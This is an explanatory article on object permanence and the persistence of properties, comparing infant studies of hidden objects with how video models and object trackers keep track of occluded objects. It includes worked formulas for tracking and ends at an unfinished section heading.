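# Object Permanence and the Persistence of Properties in Machine Perception

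## What does it mean for a machine to treat an object or a property as lasting?

Object permanence means treating an object as still existing, in a definite place, while it is out of sight. The term comes from developmental psychology, where Jean Piaget used it for an understanding he thought infants develop over roughly their first two years. Machine learning researchers now study it in programs that process video. They examine whether a program's predictions still include an object after it leaves view, and whether the object keeps its colour, size, shape and weight. A robot relies on this ability when it reaches around a cereal box for the milk, and a video generator relies on it to keep a street looking the same after the camera turns away and back.

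Suppose a red ball rolls behind a screen, and a moment later a blue ball, a red cube, two red balls, or nothing comes out the other side. All four outcomes look wrong to an adult, but for different reasons, and a program may react to one but not another. The table lists the notions that this example distinguishes, with a few extra outcomes for notions that the first four don't cover.

| Notion | What it requires | Outcome that violates it |
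|---|---|---|
| Existence | The ball is still there while the screen hides it | Nothing comes out, and the floor behind the screen is bare |
| Location | The ball moves from place to place along an unbroken path | The ball comes out from behind a second screen without crossing the gap |
| Identity | The thing that comes out is the very ball that went in | A blue ball or a red cube, if it is a different object |
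| Persistence of a visible property | Colour, size and shape have the same values as before | A blue ball or a red cube, if it is the same object |
| Constancy of appearance | A change of light, distance or angle does not count as a change in the ball | None: the mistake is the viewer's, who takes a red ball in shadow for a brown one |
| Conservation of quantity | Number and volume survive a change of arrangement or form | Two balls, where one went in |
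| Hidden properties | Mass and the like stay the same, though no single image shows them | A ball that looks the same but barely nudges a block it used to send flying |

### The ball behind the screen

*Object permanence in five month old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes the adult idea of an object in terms of both existence and location. An object cannot exist at two separate times without having existed in between, and it cannot appear in two places without having travelled from one to the other. A ball that rolls behind a screen and does not come out may simply have stopped there. It has ceased to exist only if the screen is raised and the floor behind it is bare. Seeing two balls come out also proves little if the second could have been behind the screen all along, so a good test first shows that the space is empty.

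If a red ball goes behind a screen and a blue ball comes out, the red ball may have changed colour, or it may still be behind the screen and a second ball came out, in which case no property of anything has changed. Deciding how many distinct objects there are, and which later sighting belongs to which earlier one, is called individuation, though *Infants' Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996) uses that word only for the first part and calls the second numerical identity. Lin (2024) describes infants facing the same problem when two different objects emerge by turns from behind one screen, since there may be two objects or one object with changing properties. The doubt arises because the screen hides the change, and a ball that turned blue in front of it would be one ball that had changed colour. *Bases for object individuation in infancy* (Van de Walle and colleagues, 2000) points out that adults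 see a single individual when something changes radically in plain view while moving along an unbroken path, as toy robots that transform do.

Recognising the ball when it returns also differs from treating it as having been there in the meantime. Meltzoff and Moore (1998), in *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, distinguished the two on logical grounds, and Moore and Meltzoff (2009) state explicitly that neither holding an object in mind nor re-identifying it amounts to permanence. The distinction matters for machines because a program can lose the ball, find a red round patch two seconds later, and give it the old label. Its records will then show one continuous ball, although nothing in the program represented the ball during those two seconds.

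Baillargeon treats the persistence of properties as part of the same principle, which holds that, other things being equal, objects do not appear or vanish, pass through one another, break apart, fuse, or change size, shape, pattern or colour. Baillargeon calls the constancy of size, shape, pattern and colour "unchangeableness". *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) adopts this concept, under the same name, as one of five to test in machines.

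A machine should expect an object's properties to last only if nothing happens to change them. If a red clay ball rolls behind a screen that hides a press, a red cube should come out, and the machine should expect the amount of clay to stay the same, but not the shape. Knowing that a quantity such as volume or number is unchanged by a change of form or arrangement is called conservation. Perceptual constancy concerns changes in how an object appears to the viewer. A red ball that rolls into shadow sends darker, browner light to the camera, and a program without constancy will report a change of colour that never happened. A test of whether a program expects colour to last must therefore keep the lighting the same, or it will also test perceptual constancy.

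A single frame does not show an object's mass, which can be inferred only from how things move. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes an experiment in which infants first handled three cylinders of different sizes and weights, then watched the medium one roll into a toy bug and push it halfway along a track. They looked longer if the small cylinder then pushed the bug to the end than if the large one did. The difference disappeared when the medium cylinder had pushed the bug all the way, since this gave the infants no scale for judging how far the other two should push it.

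### Two meanings of "invariant"

Engineers often describe a vision system as "invariant to colour" when changes in colour don't affect its output. This is closer to the opposite of expecting an object's colour to stay the same, which requires the system to keep track of colour.

Let f be a recogniser, which takes an image x and returns a label or a list of internal features, and let T be a recolouring of the image. The recogniser is insensitive to colour if

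f(x) = f(T(x))

for every image and every recolouring in question. Lanji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UniJEPA*, write the same condition with an approximate equality, for changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. There is only one moment in this formula. A persistence expectation needs two. Write c₁ for the ball's colour as it goes behind the screen and c₂ for its colour as it comes out. A predictor expects colour to persist if

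P(c₂ = c | c₁ = c) is high, whichever colour c is.

A program that always answers "red" will be right about a red ball, but its answer doesn't depend on the ball. Only a matched control, the same clip with a blue ball going in, shows this.

Three imaginary programs show that insensitivity to colour and an expectation that colour will last are separate properties. The first sorts objects by outline alone. It returns "ball" for both the red ball and the blue one, so it is perfectly insensitive to colour, but it has no expectation about colour. The second reads the colour in each frame correctly and assigns a high probability to the ball reappearing in the same colour, so it has the expectation without the insensitivity. The third reads colour just as well but, once the ball is out of view, assigns equal probability to each of ten colours, so it has neither property.

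The outline sorter cannot detect the switch from red to blue, and improving the predicting part of the program will not help, because the features that part receives have already lost the colour. Suppose the program's surprise at a clip is any function of the features of the frames, h(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). If T recolours the ball in every frame after the screen, each f(T(xᵢ)) equals f(xᵢ), so h receives the same inputs and returns the same number.

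The third program would also respond equally to red and blue, though for a different reason. It represents the colour but makes no prediction about it. An experimenter who sees no reaction to the blue ball cannot tell these cases apart without separately checking whether the features carry colour. *Self-supervised learning of Split Invariant Equivariant representations* (2023) tried to recover the hue of the floor and the light from the features of several image networks. For VICReg, a method that trains a network to give matching features to altered copies of the same picture, the recovered hues explained 6% of the variation. For a network trained so that its features shift predictably with colour, they explained 97%. This predictable shift is called equivariance, and *EquiMod* (2022) treats invariance as the trivial case where the shift is zero. These networks processed still images and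 are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about current video models, which would still need the same check.

Engineers often want insensitivity. A robot should pick up the same block in the same way at noon and at dusk, so *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) builds insensitivity to lighting into the robot's vision. Robots that work from three-dimensional point clouds go further and depend less on colour, but the paper notes that they lose the cue they need when an instruction mentions a colour. For recognition, *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) predicted that learned insensitivity to colour would make bird species harder to tell apart.

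Infants seem to miss some changes for a reason similar to the outline sorter's. Margoni and colleagues argue that a young infant who overlooks a hidden change of colour may well believe that objects keep their properties, but has not yet learned to include colour when representing the event. Kaldy and Leslie (2005) explain the general point in terms of binding, where a feature that never entered the object's representation can't be used later to identify the object.

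### When the hidden thing ought to change

Things often change while they are hidden, though in most of the cases so far the right answer has been that they stay as they were. Water running into a glass keeps rising when someone steps in front of it. An ice cube that melts behind the screen loses its shape and about a twelfth of its volume, but its mass stays the same.

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) test whether video models continue a process while it is out of view. They have a model start a process, such as a match burning, then block the view or turn the camera away, and check the match when it reappears. The process must have progressed in a physically possible way, and whatever was not part of it must have stayed the same. In their pouring example, the water level should rise while the cup and jug keep their material and size, so the model has to treat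 some properties as lasting and others as changing within the same scene.

This rules out the simplest strategy, which is to keep the last view and paste it back in. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) used that strategy as a baseline on clips in which a ball stops and then disappears from view. The copied view counted as "ball still there" in 97 to 98% of scenes on average. Copying a view doesn't require representing the ball as an object, so success with a stationary object is weak evidence of object permanence. With the rolling red ball, a pasted view would leave it stuck at the edge of the screen. According to *LiveWorld* (2026), earlier video world models similarly froze whole regions into static snapshots once they left the view.

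Tests are harder to score when an object should change than when it should stay the same, because a moving object could plausibly be in many places. *World Observer* (2026) criticizes several recent tests for relying on another AI model to score the results, since that model rates whether the object's reappearance looks natural but cannot verify where the object went.

### Four kinds of system and one borrowed test

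A tracker takes a target's position in an early frame and outputs its position in each later one. Some trackers, such as PermaTrack (2021), are trained to keep tracking a target through full occlusion, when another object completely hides it. A tracker outputs only the target's position and identity, and uses its colour at most as a clue for finding it again.

Self-supervised video predictors learn from unlabelled video by filling in parts hidden during training. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) has an encoder that turns the visible video into internal features and a predictor that fills in the features of the missing parts. VideoMAE (2022) fills in the missing pixels instead, and Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1 (2025) predicts the next piece of a compressed video.

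Video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro produce footage from text or an image. World models, such as Genie 3, which a user can steer, predict how a scene will develop, often in response to actions or camera movement. Many researchers now count video generators as world models too. These systems have to depict the outcome. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give them the first half of a clip and require a ball to reappear with the same identity, size and direction.

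Vision-language models take images or video together with text and answer in text, so researchers can ask them what will come out. The answer may depend more on what the model has read about balls than on the clip. Researchers also use these models as judges, but disagree about whether they should. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade their videos, whereas Zhang and colleagues used human raters because they considered such models unreliable on this kind of physics.

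Violation of expectation is a test that compares the response to an impossible event with the response to a matched possible one. Psychologists measure how long infants look at each event; for machines, the size of the prediction error serves as the surprise score. *IntPhys* (2018) was an early version for machines, and Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the pairing rule that the two scenes must be identical except for the one thing that breaks the physical law being tested. Piloto and colleagues went further and spliced their impossible videos from frames of the possible ones, so that no single frame or pair of neighbouring frames reveals which video is impossible. Paulus (2022) thinks the method rests on too many questionable assumptions even with infants and that psychology should drop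 it. With machines, the usual score averages the error over the whole picture, so the extra error may be nowhere near the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared this overall score with the error at the place and time of the violation, using a V-JEPA model they had trained on video from infants' head cameras. The two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs at an early stage of training, but agreed on about 89% by the end.

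## What do infants expect to stay the same, and from what age?

Piaget judged whether infants believed a hidden object still existed by whether they searched for it. He covered an attractive toy with a cloth while the infant watched. Infants younger than about 9 months did not lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that a toy out of sight was, for them, "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes". Later researchers mostly confirmed his observations but disputed his interpretation. Researchers who measured looking instead of reaching have reported the first signs of object permanence at three and a half months.

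### Reaching for a hidden toy

Piaget himself knew of earlier signs. According to Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, he noticed that infants of 4 to 9 months who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path. He discounted this because the infants might only be continuing a movement they had already begun. He thought infants showed a belief that an object exists apart from their own actions only when they tried several ways to reach it, as when a 9-month-old lifts a cushion, pulls it aside and then gropes behind it.

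Infants who can search for hidden objects still make the A-not-B error, which is common between 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, and the infant reaches for A. Piaget took this as a sign that the infant's understanding of objects was still fragile.

Later experiments give reasons to doubt that reading. Adele Diamond varied the wait between hiding the toy and letting the infant search, and infants who made the error stopped making it when the wait fell to two or three seconds, according to *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions*. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* reports that infants of 8 months also look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong one of two hiding places, so they may keep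 track of the right place at an age when they still reach for the wrong one. The result that fits Piaget's account worst comes from experiments cited in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*. Infants made the error even when the experimenters had hidden nothing, which a poor understanding of hidden objects can't explain. Two-year-olds made it too when the reaching was harder. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, a 2026 review, describes the task as one of the most widely used measures of early executive function, which includes holding information in mind and suppressing a habitual response.

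### Looking instead of reaching

Infants begin to search for hidden objects at about the age when they begin to combine two actions on different objects, such as pulling away a cloth and then grasping a toy. Younger infants might therefore fail Piaget's task because they can't organise the movements. The 1985 experiment by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman removed this difficulty by requiring infants only to look.

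A wooden screen lay flat and swung up and over, like a drawbridge, through 180 degrees. Twenty-one infants, aged five months and twelve days on average, watched it until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees, and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box in its original place.

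The infants had just grown bored with the full swing, so an infant who had forgotten the box should have preferred the shorter, newer movement. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible full swing in all three pairs of trials. Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, out of the screen's path, and showed no overall preference.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, tested younger infants. At four and a half months, they looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and the possible one for 17.7. Infants of the same age who saw the same movements without a box looked for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds. The younger group, aged three and a half to four months, showed no reliable difference overall. Baillargeon then divided them by how quickly they had lost interest in the bare screen. The nine fast ones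 looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and the possible one for 14.7, while the eleven slow ones looked for 23.5 and 27.7. A division made after seeing the data is weak evidence on its own, so Baillargeon repeated the experiment with 24 more infants and a Mr. Potato Head toy, and found the same split. The claim about three and a half months therefore holds for only about half of the infants tested. Baillargeon left open whether infants are born with object permanence or learn it quickly. Experiments with newborn chicks address this question more directly.

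Infants also seem to expect hidden objects to follow a connected, unobstructed path. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found this expectation at 6 and 10 months, but found no sign that 4- and 6-month-olds expected a hidden object to keep moving smoothly in the same direction.

Karen Wynn (1992) extended the method to number. Infants of 4 and 5 months watched Mickey Mouse figures join or leave others behind a screen. They looked longer when one figure and one more turned out to make one or three rather than two, and when taking one from two left two rather than one. Wynn concluded that infants calculate the exact results of simple sums. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* says the results are robust but have sparked theoretical debate. A more modest explanation is that infants keep a separate record of each figure, which would let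 them notice a missing or extra one without doing any arithmetic. Van de Walle and colleagues similarly note that telling one object from two does not require a symbol for "one" or "two". Wynn's result does not conflict with older children's failure at Piaget's conservation tasks, which test something else.

Clumsiness may not fully explain why young infants don't search for hidden objects. Yuko Munakata and colleagues (1997) taught 7-month-olds a simple action that brought a toy within reach. The infants used it more often when they could see the toy through a transparent screen than when an opaque one hid it, though the action was equally hard in both cases. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) cites this work as a reason to doubt that looking simply reveals knowledge that infants can't yet act on. An infant's record of a hidden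 object may instead be strong enough to affect looking but too weak to guide a search.

### One object or two?

When objects move in and out of view, infants have to work out whether they are seeing the same object again or a different one, and the cue they use most reliably is the object's path. The drawbridge task doesn't require this judgment. *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) tested 4-month-olds with two narrow screens. In experiments of this kind, an object goes behind one screen and an identical object comes out from behind the other, but nothing crosses the gap. The experimenters then remove the screens, and infants look longer if there is only one object. If an object does cross the gap, infants don't reliably expect either one or two. Xu and Carey point out that this is strictly correct, since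 any number of identical objects could be behind the screens.

Xu and Carey repeated the two-screen test with 10-month-olds, then ran a one-screen version in which appearance was the only clue to the number of toys. A toy emerged from one side of the screen and went back, and then a different kind of toy emerged from the other side. An adult concludes that there are two toys. When the experimenters removed the screen and revealed only one, 12-month-olds showed surprise, but 10-month-olds showed no sign of it. *Infants’ ability to use object kind information for object individuation* reports the same age difference in a test with nothing hidden. Twelve-month-olds treated a cup sitting on a shoe as two objects, but 10-month-olds did so only if they saw one move separately.

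Xu and Carey suggest that infants start with a general idea of an object, whose identity depends on its path, and only later learn about kinds such as ducks and cups. This order makes sense because paths work the same way for every object, while the changes an object can survive depend on its kind. For example, a plant may be bigger than it was yesterday because it has grown, but chairs do not grow, so a bigger chair must be a different one. An infant who does not yet know which kinds of things grow should do better by relying on the path.

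Adults also give the path great weight. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992) proposed that the visual system opens a temporary record, or "object file", for each thing it follows. The file stays attached to the object as it moves, and its contents, such as colour, shape and name, can change without the system opening a new file. In one of their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside outlined shapes and vanished, the shapes moved, and a letter then appeared in one of them. People named the letter faster if it had appeared earlier in that same shape than if it had appeared in another, so their information about the letter had stayed linked to the shape as it moved. Kahneman and colleagues gave the example of onlookers who take something in the sky for a bird, then a plane, then Superman, but refer to the same "it" throughout.

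A related case is the tunnel effect, which Luke Burke described in 1952. When a moving object passes behind a screen and another emerges from the far side at the right moment, adults often see a single object that has passed through a tunnel, even if its colour or shape is different. If a red ball goes in and a blue ball comes out, for example, an adult may see one ball that turned blue, even if they would conclude on reflection that there were two. An object's path can therefore matter more than its appearance in whether adults see one object or two, although bad timing breaks the effect.

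Infants' reactions to a changed object are hard to interpret. T. G. R. Bower reported that 5-month-olds' eye movements were disrupted when one toy went behind a screen and a different one came out. Xu and Carey note that other laboratories found no such disruption at 5, 9 or even 18 months, perhaps because infants' eyes follow any moving object. Gerald Gratch (1982) looked for surprise instead and saw it at 9 and 16 months, but not at 5. Even a surprised infant may think that a rabbit has turned into a ball, without realizing that there are two toys. That infant would expect a toy's properties to persist but would not have individuated the toys. An infant's next actions can be more informative. When LeCompte and Gratch (1972) secretly swapped a hidden toy for another, 9-month-olds were mildly puzzled by the new one, whereas most 18-month-olds searched for the missing toy.

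### Shape and size come before pattern and colour

Wilcox (1999) found in *Object individuation* that infants use some differences in appearance much earlier than 12 months. A ball went behind a screen, and an object that differed from it in a single feature came out the other side. The screen was either wide enough to hide both objects at once or too narrow. Infants who take them for two objects should be puzzled by the narrow screen and look longer, because both could not fit behind it, but infants who take them for one object have no such reason to.

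| Difference between the objects | Age | Looking time, narrow screen | Looking time, wide screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 4.5 months | 37.5 s | 25.0 s |
| Size | 4.5 months | 37.0 s | 19.6 s |
| Pattern | 4.5 months | 28.0 s | 26.3 s |
| Pattern | 7.5 months | 41.4 s | 19.4 s |
| Colour | 7.5 and 9.5 months | 23.6 s | 24.5 s |
| Colour | 11.5 months | 40.0 s | 25.8 s |

When Wilcox used identical objects as a control, screen width made no reliable difference. The order of the features is more trustworthy than the exact ages, because each average comes from only six or seven infants, or twelve where the table combines two ages.

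The younger infants could tell red from green. Wilcox showed another group of 7.5-month-olds a red ball until they were used to it and then a green one. They looked at the green ball for 40.9 seconds, compared with 22.8 for infants who had seen green all along. These infants were therefore only partly like a program that sorts objects by outline alone, because they registered the colour and remembered it from one trial to the next but did not use it to decide how many balls there were. Infants could also learn to use colour this way earlier than they otherwise would. In preliminary experiments by Chapa and Wilcox, 9.5-month-olds did so after watching green containers being used to pound a nail and red ones to pour salt.

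Counting balls by their colour depends on expecting each ball to keep its colour. If balls often changed colour, seeing a green ball and then a red one would not be evidence of two balls. Wilcox gives the example of adults who know that heat turns a certain green ball red and that the screen is a heater. They would conclude that there is only one ball.

These results seem to contradict those of Xu and Carey, whose 10-month-olds failed with toys that differed in many ways at once. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, attribute the conflict to what the tests demand. An infant watching the narrow screen only has to notice that a single continuing event doesn't make sense. In Xu and Carey's test, the screen is removed and the infant has to recall the earlier event and compare it with a new scene. This explanation is plausible, but others also have support. Infants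 of 12 months can use a difference in shape between two kinds of object but fail to use similar differences within a kind, such as between two cups. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) caution that kind may not be what matters, because objects of different kinds usually differ in more ways than objects of the same kind. *Why Not Just Features?* goes further, arguing that infants may not be counting objects in any of these tests and may only have learned how features usually change in familiar events.

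Knowing that there are two objects also differs from remembering which two. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* uses the word "identification" only for the latter. Alan Leslie and colleagues (1998) showed 12-month-olds a red circle and a green circle that came out from behind a screen one at a time. According to Wilcox, the infants expected to find two circles when the screen was removed, but did not look longer if both were red. When the objects were a circle and a triangle, they did look longer at two triangles. At 12 months, then, infants could use colour to tell that there were two circles without remembering which colour each one was.

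### The same height, noticed in one event and missed in another

The ages also depend on how an object disappears. Hespos and Baillargeon (2001) lowered a tall object either behind a container or into it, until only the knob on top showed. In the impossible events, the container was only about half as tall as the object. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the impossible event when the object went behind the container, but not when it went inside. Infants did not look longer at the impossible containment event until about seven and a half months, although the object and the visible result were nearly the same in both cases.

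Baillargeon and colleagues proposed that infants sort events into categories such as occlusion, containment, collision and support. In each category, infants begin with a simple all-or-none rule, for example that an object behind a screen is out of sight. They then gradually learn which features help to predict the outcome, separately for each category. An infant can therefore include height when representing occlusion events months before doing so for containment events. Wilcox explains in the same way why infants start using colour late, since an object's size and shape determine whether a screen can hide it, but its colour rarely affects what happens.

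Wang and Baillargeon (2005) tested this explanation by trying to change what infants noticed. Infants normally don't notice anything wrong when a short cover lowered over a tall object hides all of it until they are about 12 months old. The experimenters first placed the cover in front of the object (an occlusion event), then lowered it over the object. Infants of 8 months now noticed the problem. Seeing the cover and object side by side had apparently led them to include height in their record of the event, and they kept using it when the event changed. This is strong evidence for the view of Margoni and colleagues that infants who miss such a change believe that properties last but lack the information to detect the change. It would therefore be misleading to give a single age at which infants expect size to persist. It also means that a machine that passes a test with a screen may still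 fail one with a box.

### Does longer looking mean surprise?

Infants may look longer at an event because it surprises them, because it is new, or because it is familiar and they are still taking it in. In Hunter and Ames's widely used model, infants prefer familiar things at first and new things once they have processed the familiar ones. *ManyBabies 5*, a project across many laboratories, set out to test this shift. Marshall Haith suggested that short-lived afterimages might explain some of the evidence for object permanence.

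Bogartz and colleagues put the problem into a formula for the drawbridge. In slightly simpler notation, an infant's looking time is

L ± S ± B ± P

where L is the general level of looking, S is the effect of a change in the screen's swing, B is the effect of a box appearing or disappearing since habituation, and P is the effect of impossibility. Each effect has a plus sign when its condition holds and a minus sign otherwise. After habituation to the full swing without a box, the model gives

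impossible event: L − S + B + P

possible event: L + S + B − P

and the difference is 2P − 2S. Longer looking at the impossible event could therefore come from a positive P, which would mean that the infants noticed the impossibility. It could also come from a negative S, which would mean that they still preferred the familiar swing and may have known nothing about the hidden box.

Bogartz and colleagues separated the two by habituating 36 infants aged five and a half months to one of three events and then testing all of them on four. Novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times well, and adding P did not improve the fit. The group habituated as in 1985 looked for 13.9 seconds at the impossible event and 18.7 at the possible one, the opposite of the original result, although the difference was not statistically significant. Infants habituated to the impossible event did not take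 longer to lose interest either. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those given three familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those given seven. Cashon and Cohen (2000) also interpreted the looking of 8-month-olds in terms of familiarity and novelty.

This is a serious failure to replicate, but it doesn't explain Baillargeon's own figures. In the model, the difference between looking times for the full and short swings is −2S when there is no box. Without a box, the 4.5-month-olds looked at the full swing for 15.1 seconds and the short swing for 16.2, so S was slightly positive and they had no preference for the familiar swing. If S was the same for the infants who saw the box, familiarity can't explain their difference of 11.5 seconds. A critic could reply that S differed, because a new box makes the scene harder to take in and might make infants prefer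 the familiar movement. The results at three and a half months make that reply less convincing. Infants who have processed the screen least should prefer the familiar swing most, but the infants who looked longer at it were those who had habituated fast.

Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004) showed four-month-olds only test events, without habituation, so the infants could not have acquired a preference from earlier trials. They still looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen or into a narrow container. Looking time remains open to other objections, because one event might still be more interesting to look at.

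*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 76 studies and 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at expected but visually new events than at the last familiar one. The effects were similar in size, at 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations, but had different predictors. Infants who had habituated more strongly reacted more to visual novelty but no more to unexpected events, while older infants reacted less to unexpected events but no less to visual novelty. If both effects were only responses to novelty, the same factors should have predicted both.

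Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence of publication bias. One test suggested that small studies of unexpected events with weak or negative results were missing, while another found no such gap. Their evidence bears only indirectly on hidden objects, since most of the papers they included concern people and other agents, and they included neither of Baillargeon's drawbridge papers. Their evidence supports the general method more than it supports any particular age for object permanence.

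Other measures do not always agree with looking time. *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) compared 6-month-olds' reactions to a new object and to an object the experimenters had secretly switched. Looking time rose equally for both, but the infants showed more social looking after the switch. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (Pätzold and Liszkowski, 2020) measured the width of infants' pupils as a screen opened on an object or an empty space. The empty space looked the same whether or not the infant had reason to expect an object there, so any difference in pupil width had to come from the expectation. There was a difference at 18 months but not at 10. Many 10-month-olds will lift a cloth to find a toy, so the lack of a difference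 is weak evidence that they had forgotten the object. They may not keep an object in mind unless they want it, or pupil width may be a poor measure at that age.

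## How do tracking systems keep hold of an object they cannot see?

A tracker can keep track of a hidden object by estimating its position from how it was moving, or by storing what it looked like and searching for it later. Only the first method gives the object a definite place while it is hidden, which object permanence requires. However, the strongest trackers of 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on stored appearance. They are good at reporting that an object is out of view but much worse at finding it again.

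### Detect, predict, match, delete

The classical method is tracking by detection, which *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) traces through programs such as SORT (2016) and ByteTrack (2022). A typical tracker of this kind repeats four steps for every frame.

1. **Detect.** A detector finds the objects in the frame without using earlier frames, and gives each one a box and a confidence score.
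2. **Predict.** A motion model moves each track, which is the record of one object, to where that object should be by now.
3. **Match.** The tracker pairs predicted boxes with detected boxes by position, appearance or both. A detection without a partner starts a new track.
4. **Delete.** A track without a partner continues on prediction alone. After a set number of misses in a row, the tracker deletes it.

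The usual motion model assumes constant velocity. If an object was at position x and moving at v pixels per frame, the model puts it at x + kv after k hidden frames, so an error in v makes the predicted position less accurate with every frame. Suppose a ball 40 pixels wide rolls behind a screen at 5 pixels per frame, but the tracker has measured its speed as 6. After 10 frames, the predicted box is 10 pixels too far along. Trackers often score a match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The IoU here is 30/50, or 0.6, which is still a good match. After 40 frames the boxes don't overlap at all, and a tracker that matches by position alone will treat the returning ball as a new object.

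*Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2023) points out that this model is reliable only if the camera is still and the object's velocity hardly changes while it is hidden. The model also assumes steady motion, which goes beyond what Spelke and colleagues found in infants of 4 and 6 months.

The deletion rule causes a different problem. With a limit of 30 misses, a tracker drops the ball after one second of ordinary video, whether the ball is behind the screen or the detector has missed it in plain view. Raising the limit keeps the ball's track longer, but also keeps the tracks of objects that have left for good, which the tracker may then assign to other objects that pass by.

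*Object Permanence Filter for Robust Tracking with Interactive Robots* (2024) describes a way to treat the two kinds of miss differently. The filter first checks whether the object is occluded and infers from the positions of neighbouring objects which one is blocking it. It then uses the hidden object's recent path to decide whether the object was moving. If it was, the filter continues the motion and updates the uncertainty of its estimate until the object reappears. Without this step, the estimate would stay at the object's last observed position.

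### The probability that a hidden object still exists

Instead of counting misses, a tracker can calculate the probability r that the object exists. It needs two other numbers for this. The chance of survival, pS, is the probability that an object present in one frame is still in the scene in the next. The chance of detection, pD, is the probability that the detector finds the object if it is there. Before looking at the new frame, the tracker allows for the possibility that the object has gone:

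r' = pS · r

Suppose the detector then finds nothing. Either the object is there and the detector missed it, which has probability r'(1 − pD), or the object isn't there, which has probability 1 − r'. These add up to 1 − pD·r'. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the object exists is the share that comes from a missed object:

r = r'(1 − pD) / (1 − pD·r')

This version ignores false detections. The table starts from r = 0.95 and pS = 0.99 and shows how r changes over three misses in a row.

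| Misses | In the open, pD = 0.9 | Mostly covered, pD = 0.3 | Fully hidden, pD = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

When pD is 0, the formula reduces to r = r', because failing to detect an undetectable object is no evidence that it has gone. All three columns use the same rule and starting belief, so whether the tracker keeps the object depends on whether it lowers pD when something blocks its view. Permanence in this kind of system therefore comes from modelling occlusion. A tracker that leaves pD at 0.9 will lose a ball behind a screen within three frames.

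The same calculation gives a simple version of violation of expectation. Suppose someone raises the screen after three hidden frames and the floor is bare. With the screen up, pD returns to 0.9. A tracker that had set pD to 0 while the ball was hidden gave this outcome a probability of only about 0.18. A tracker that had kept pD at 0.9 gave it about 0.99, because it had already almost ruled out the ball.

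The chance of survival, pS, also matters when an object is hidden for longer. At pS = 0.99 per frame, even a tracker that has recognised the occlusion will put the probability that the ball still exists below one half after 64 frames, or about two seconds. That value may suit a pedestrian near the edge of the picture, who could walk out of it. A ball behind a solid screen has almost no chance of leaving unseen, so its pS should be very close to 1. Setting both numbers well requires some knowledge of the scene, such as which surface is in front and where objects can leave. If the tracker wrongly infers an occlusion, it will keep tracking an object that isn't there.

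### Recognising the object when it returns

If the prediction has drifted too far for the boxes to overlap, the tracker can still recognise the ball by its appearance. To do this, it uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image of an object. Engineers train the network on many pictures so that two views of the same object get similar embeddings and views of different objects get dissimilar ones. A common training rule takes a picture a, another picture p of the same object and a picture n of a different one, and requires

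d(a, p) + m ≤ d(a, n)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a safety margin. The tracker stores the embedding of each object it follows. When an unmatched object appears, the tracker compares its embedding with those of recently lost tracks and revives the closest one if it is close enough.

Embeddings can't separate identical balls, and they can mislead if they depend on something that may change, such as the colour of a person's clothes. A tracker can also lose an object's history when the object's apparent category changes, as the software in an Uber test car did before the car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

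Liu and Caesar (2023), in *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence*, built a system for labelling recorded driving data. It runs an ordinary tracker first. A re-identification module then joins the pieces of track from before and after each occlusion, and another module uses a lane map to fill in the missing path, so the finished record shows one car on a continuous path. The system could join the pieces only because the recording included the car's return, so this is re-identification, which Meltzoff and Moore distinguished from permanence. The distinction hardly matters for labelling data, but a self-driving car on the road has to act before the other vehicle reappears.

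### Training networks to locate hidden objects

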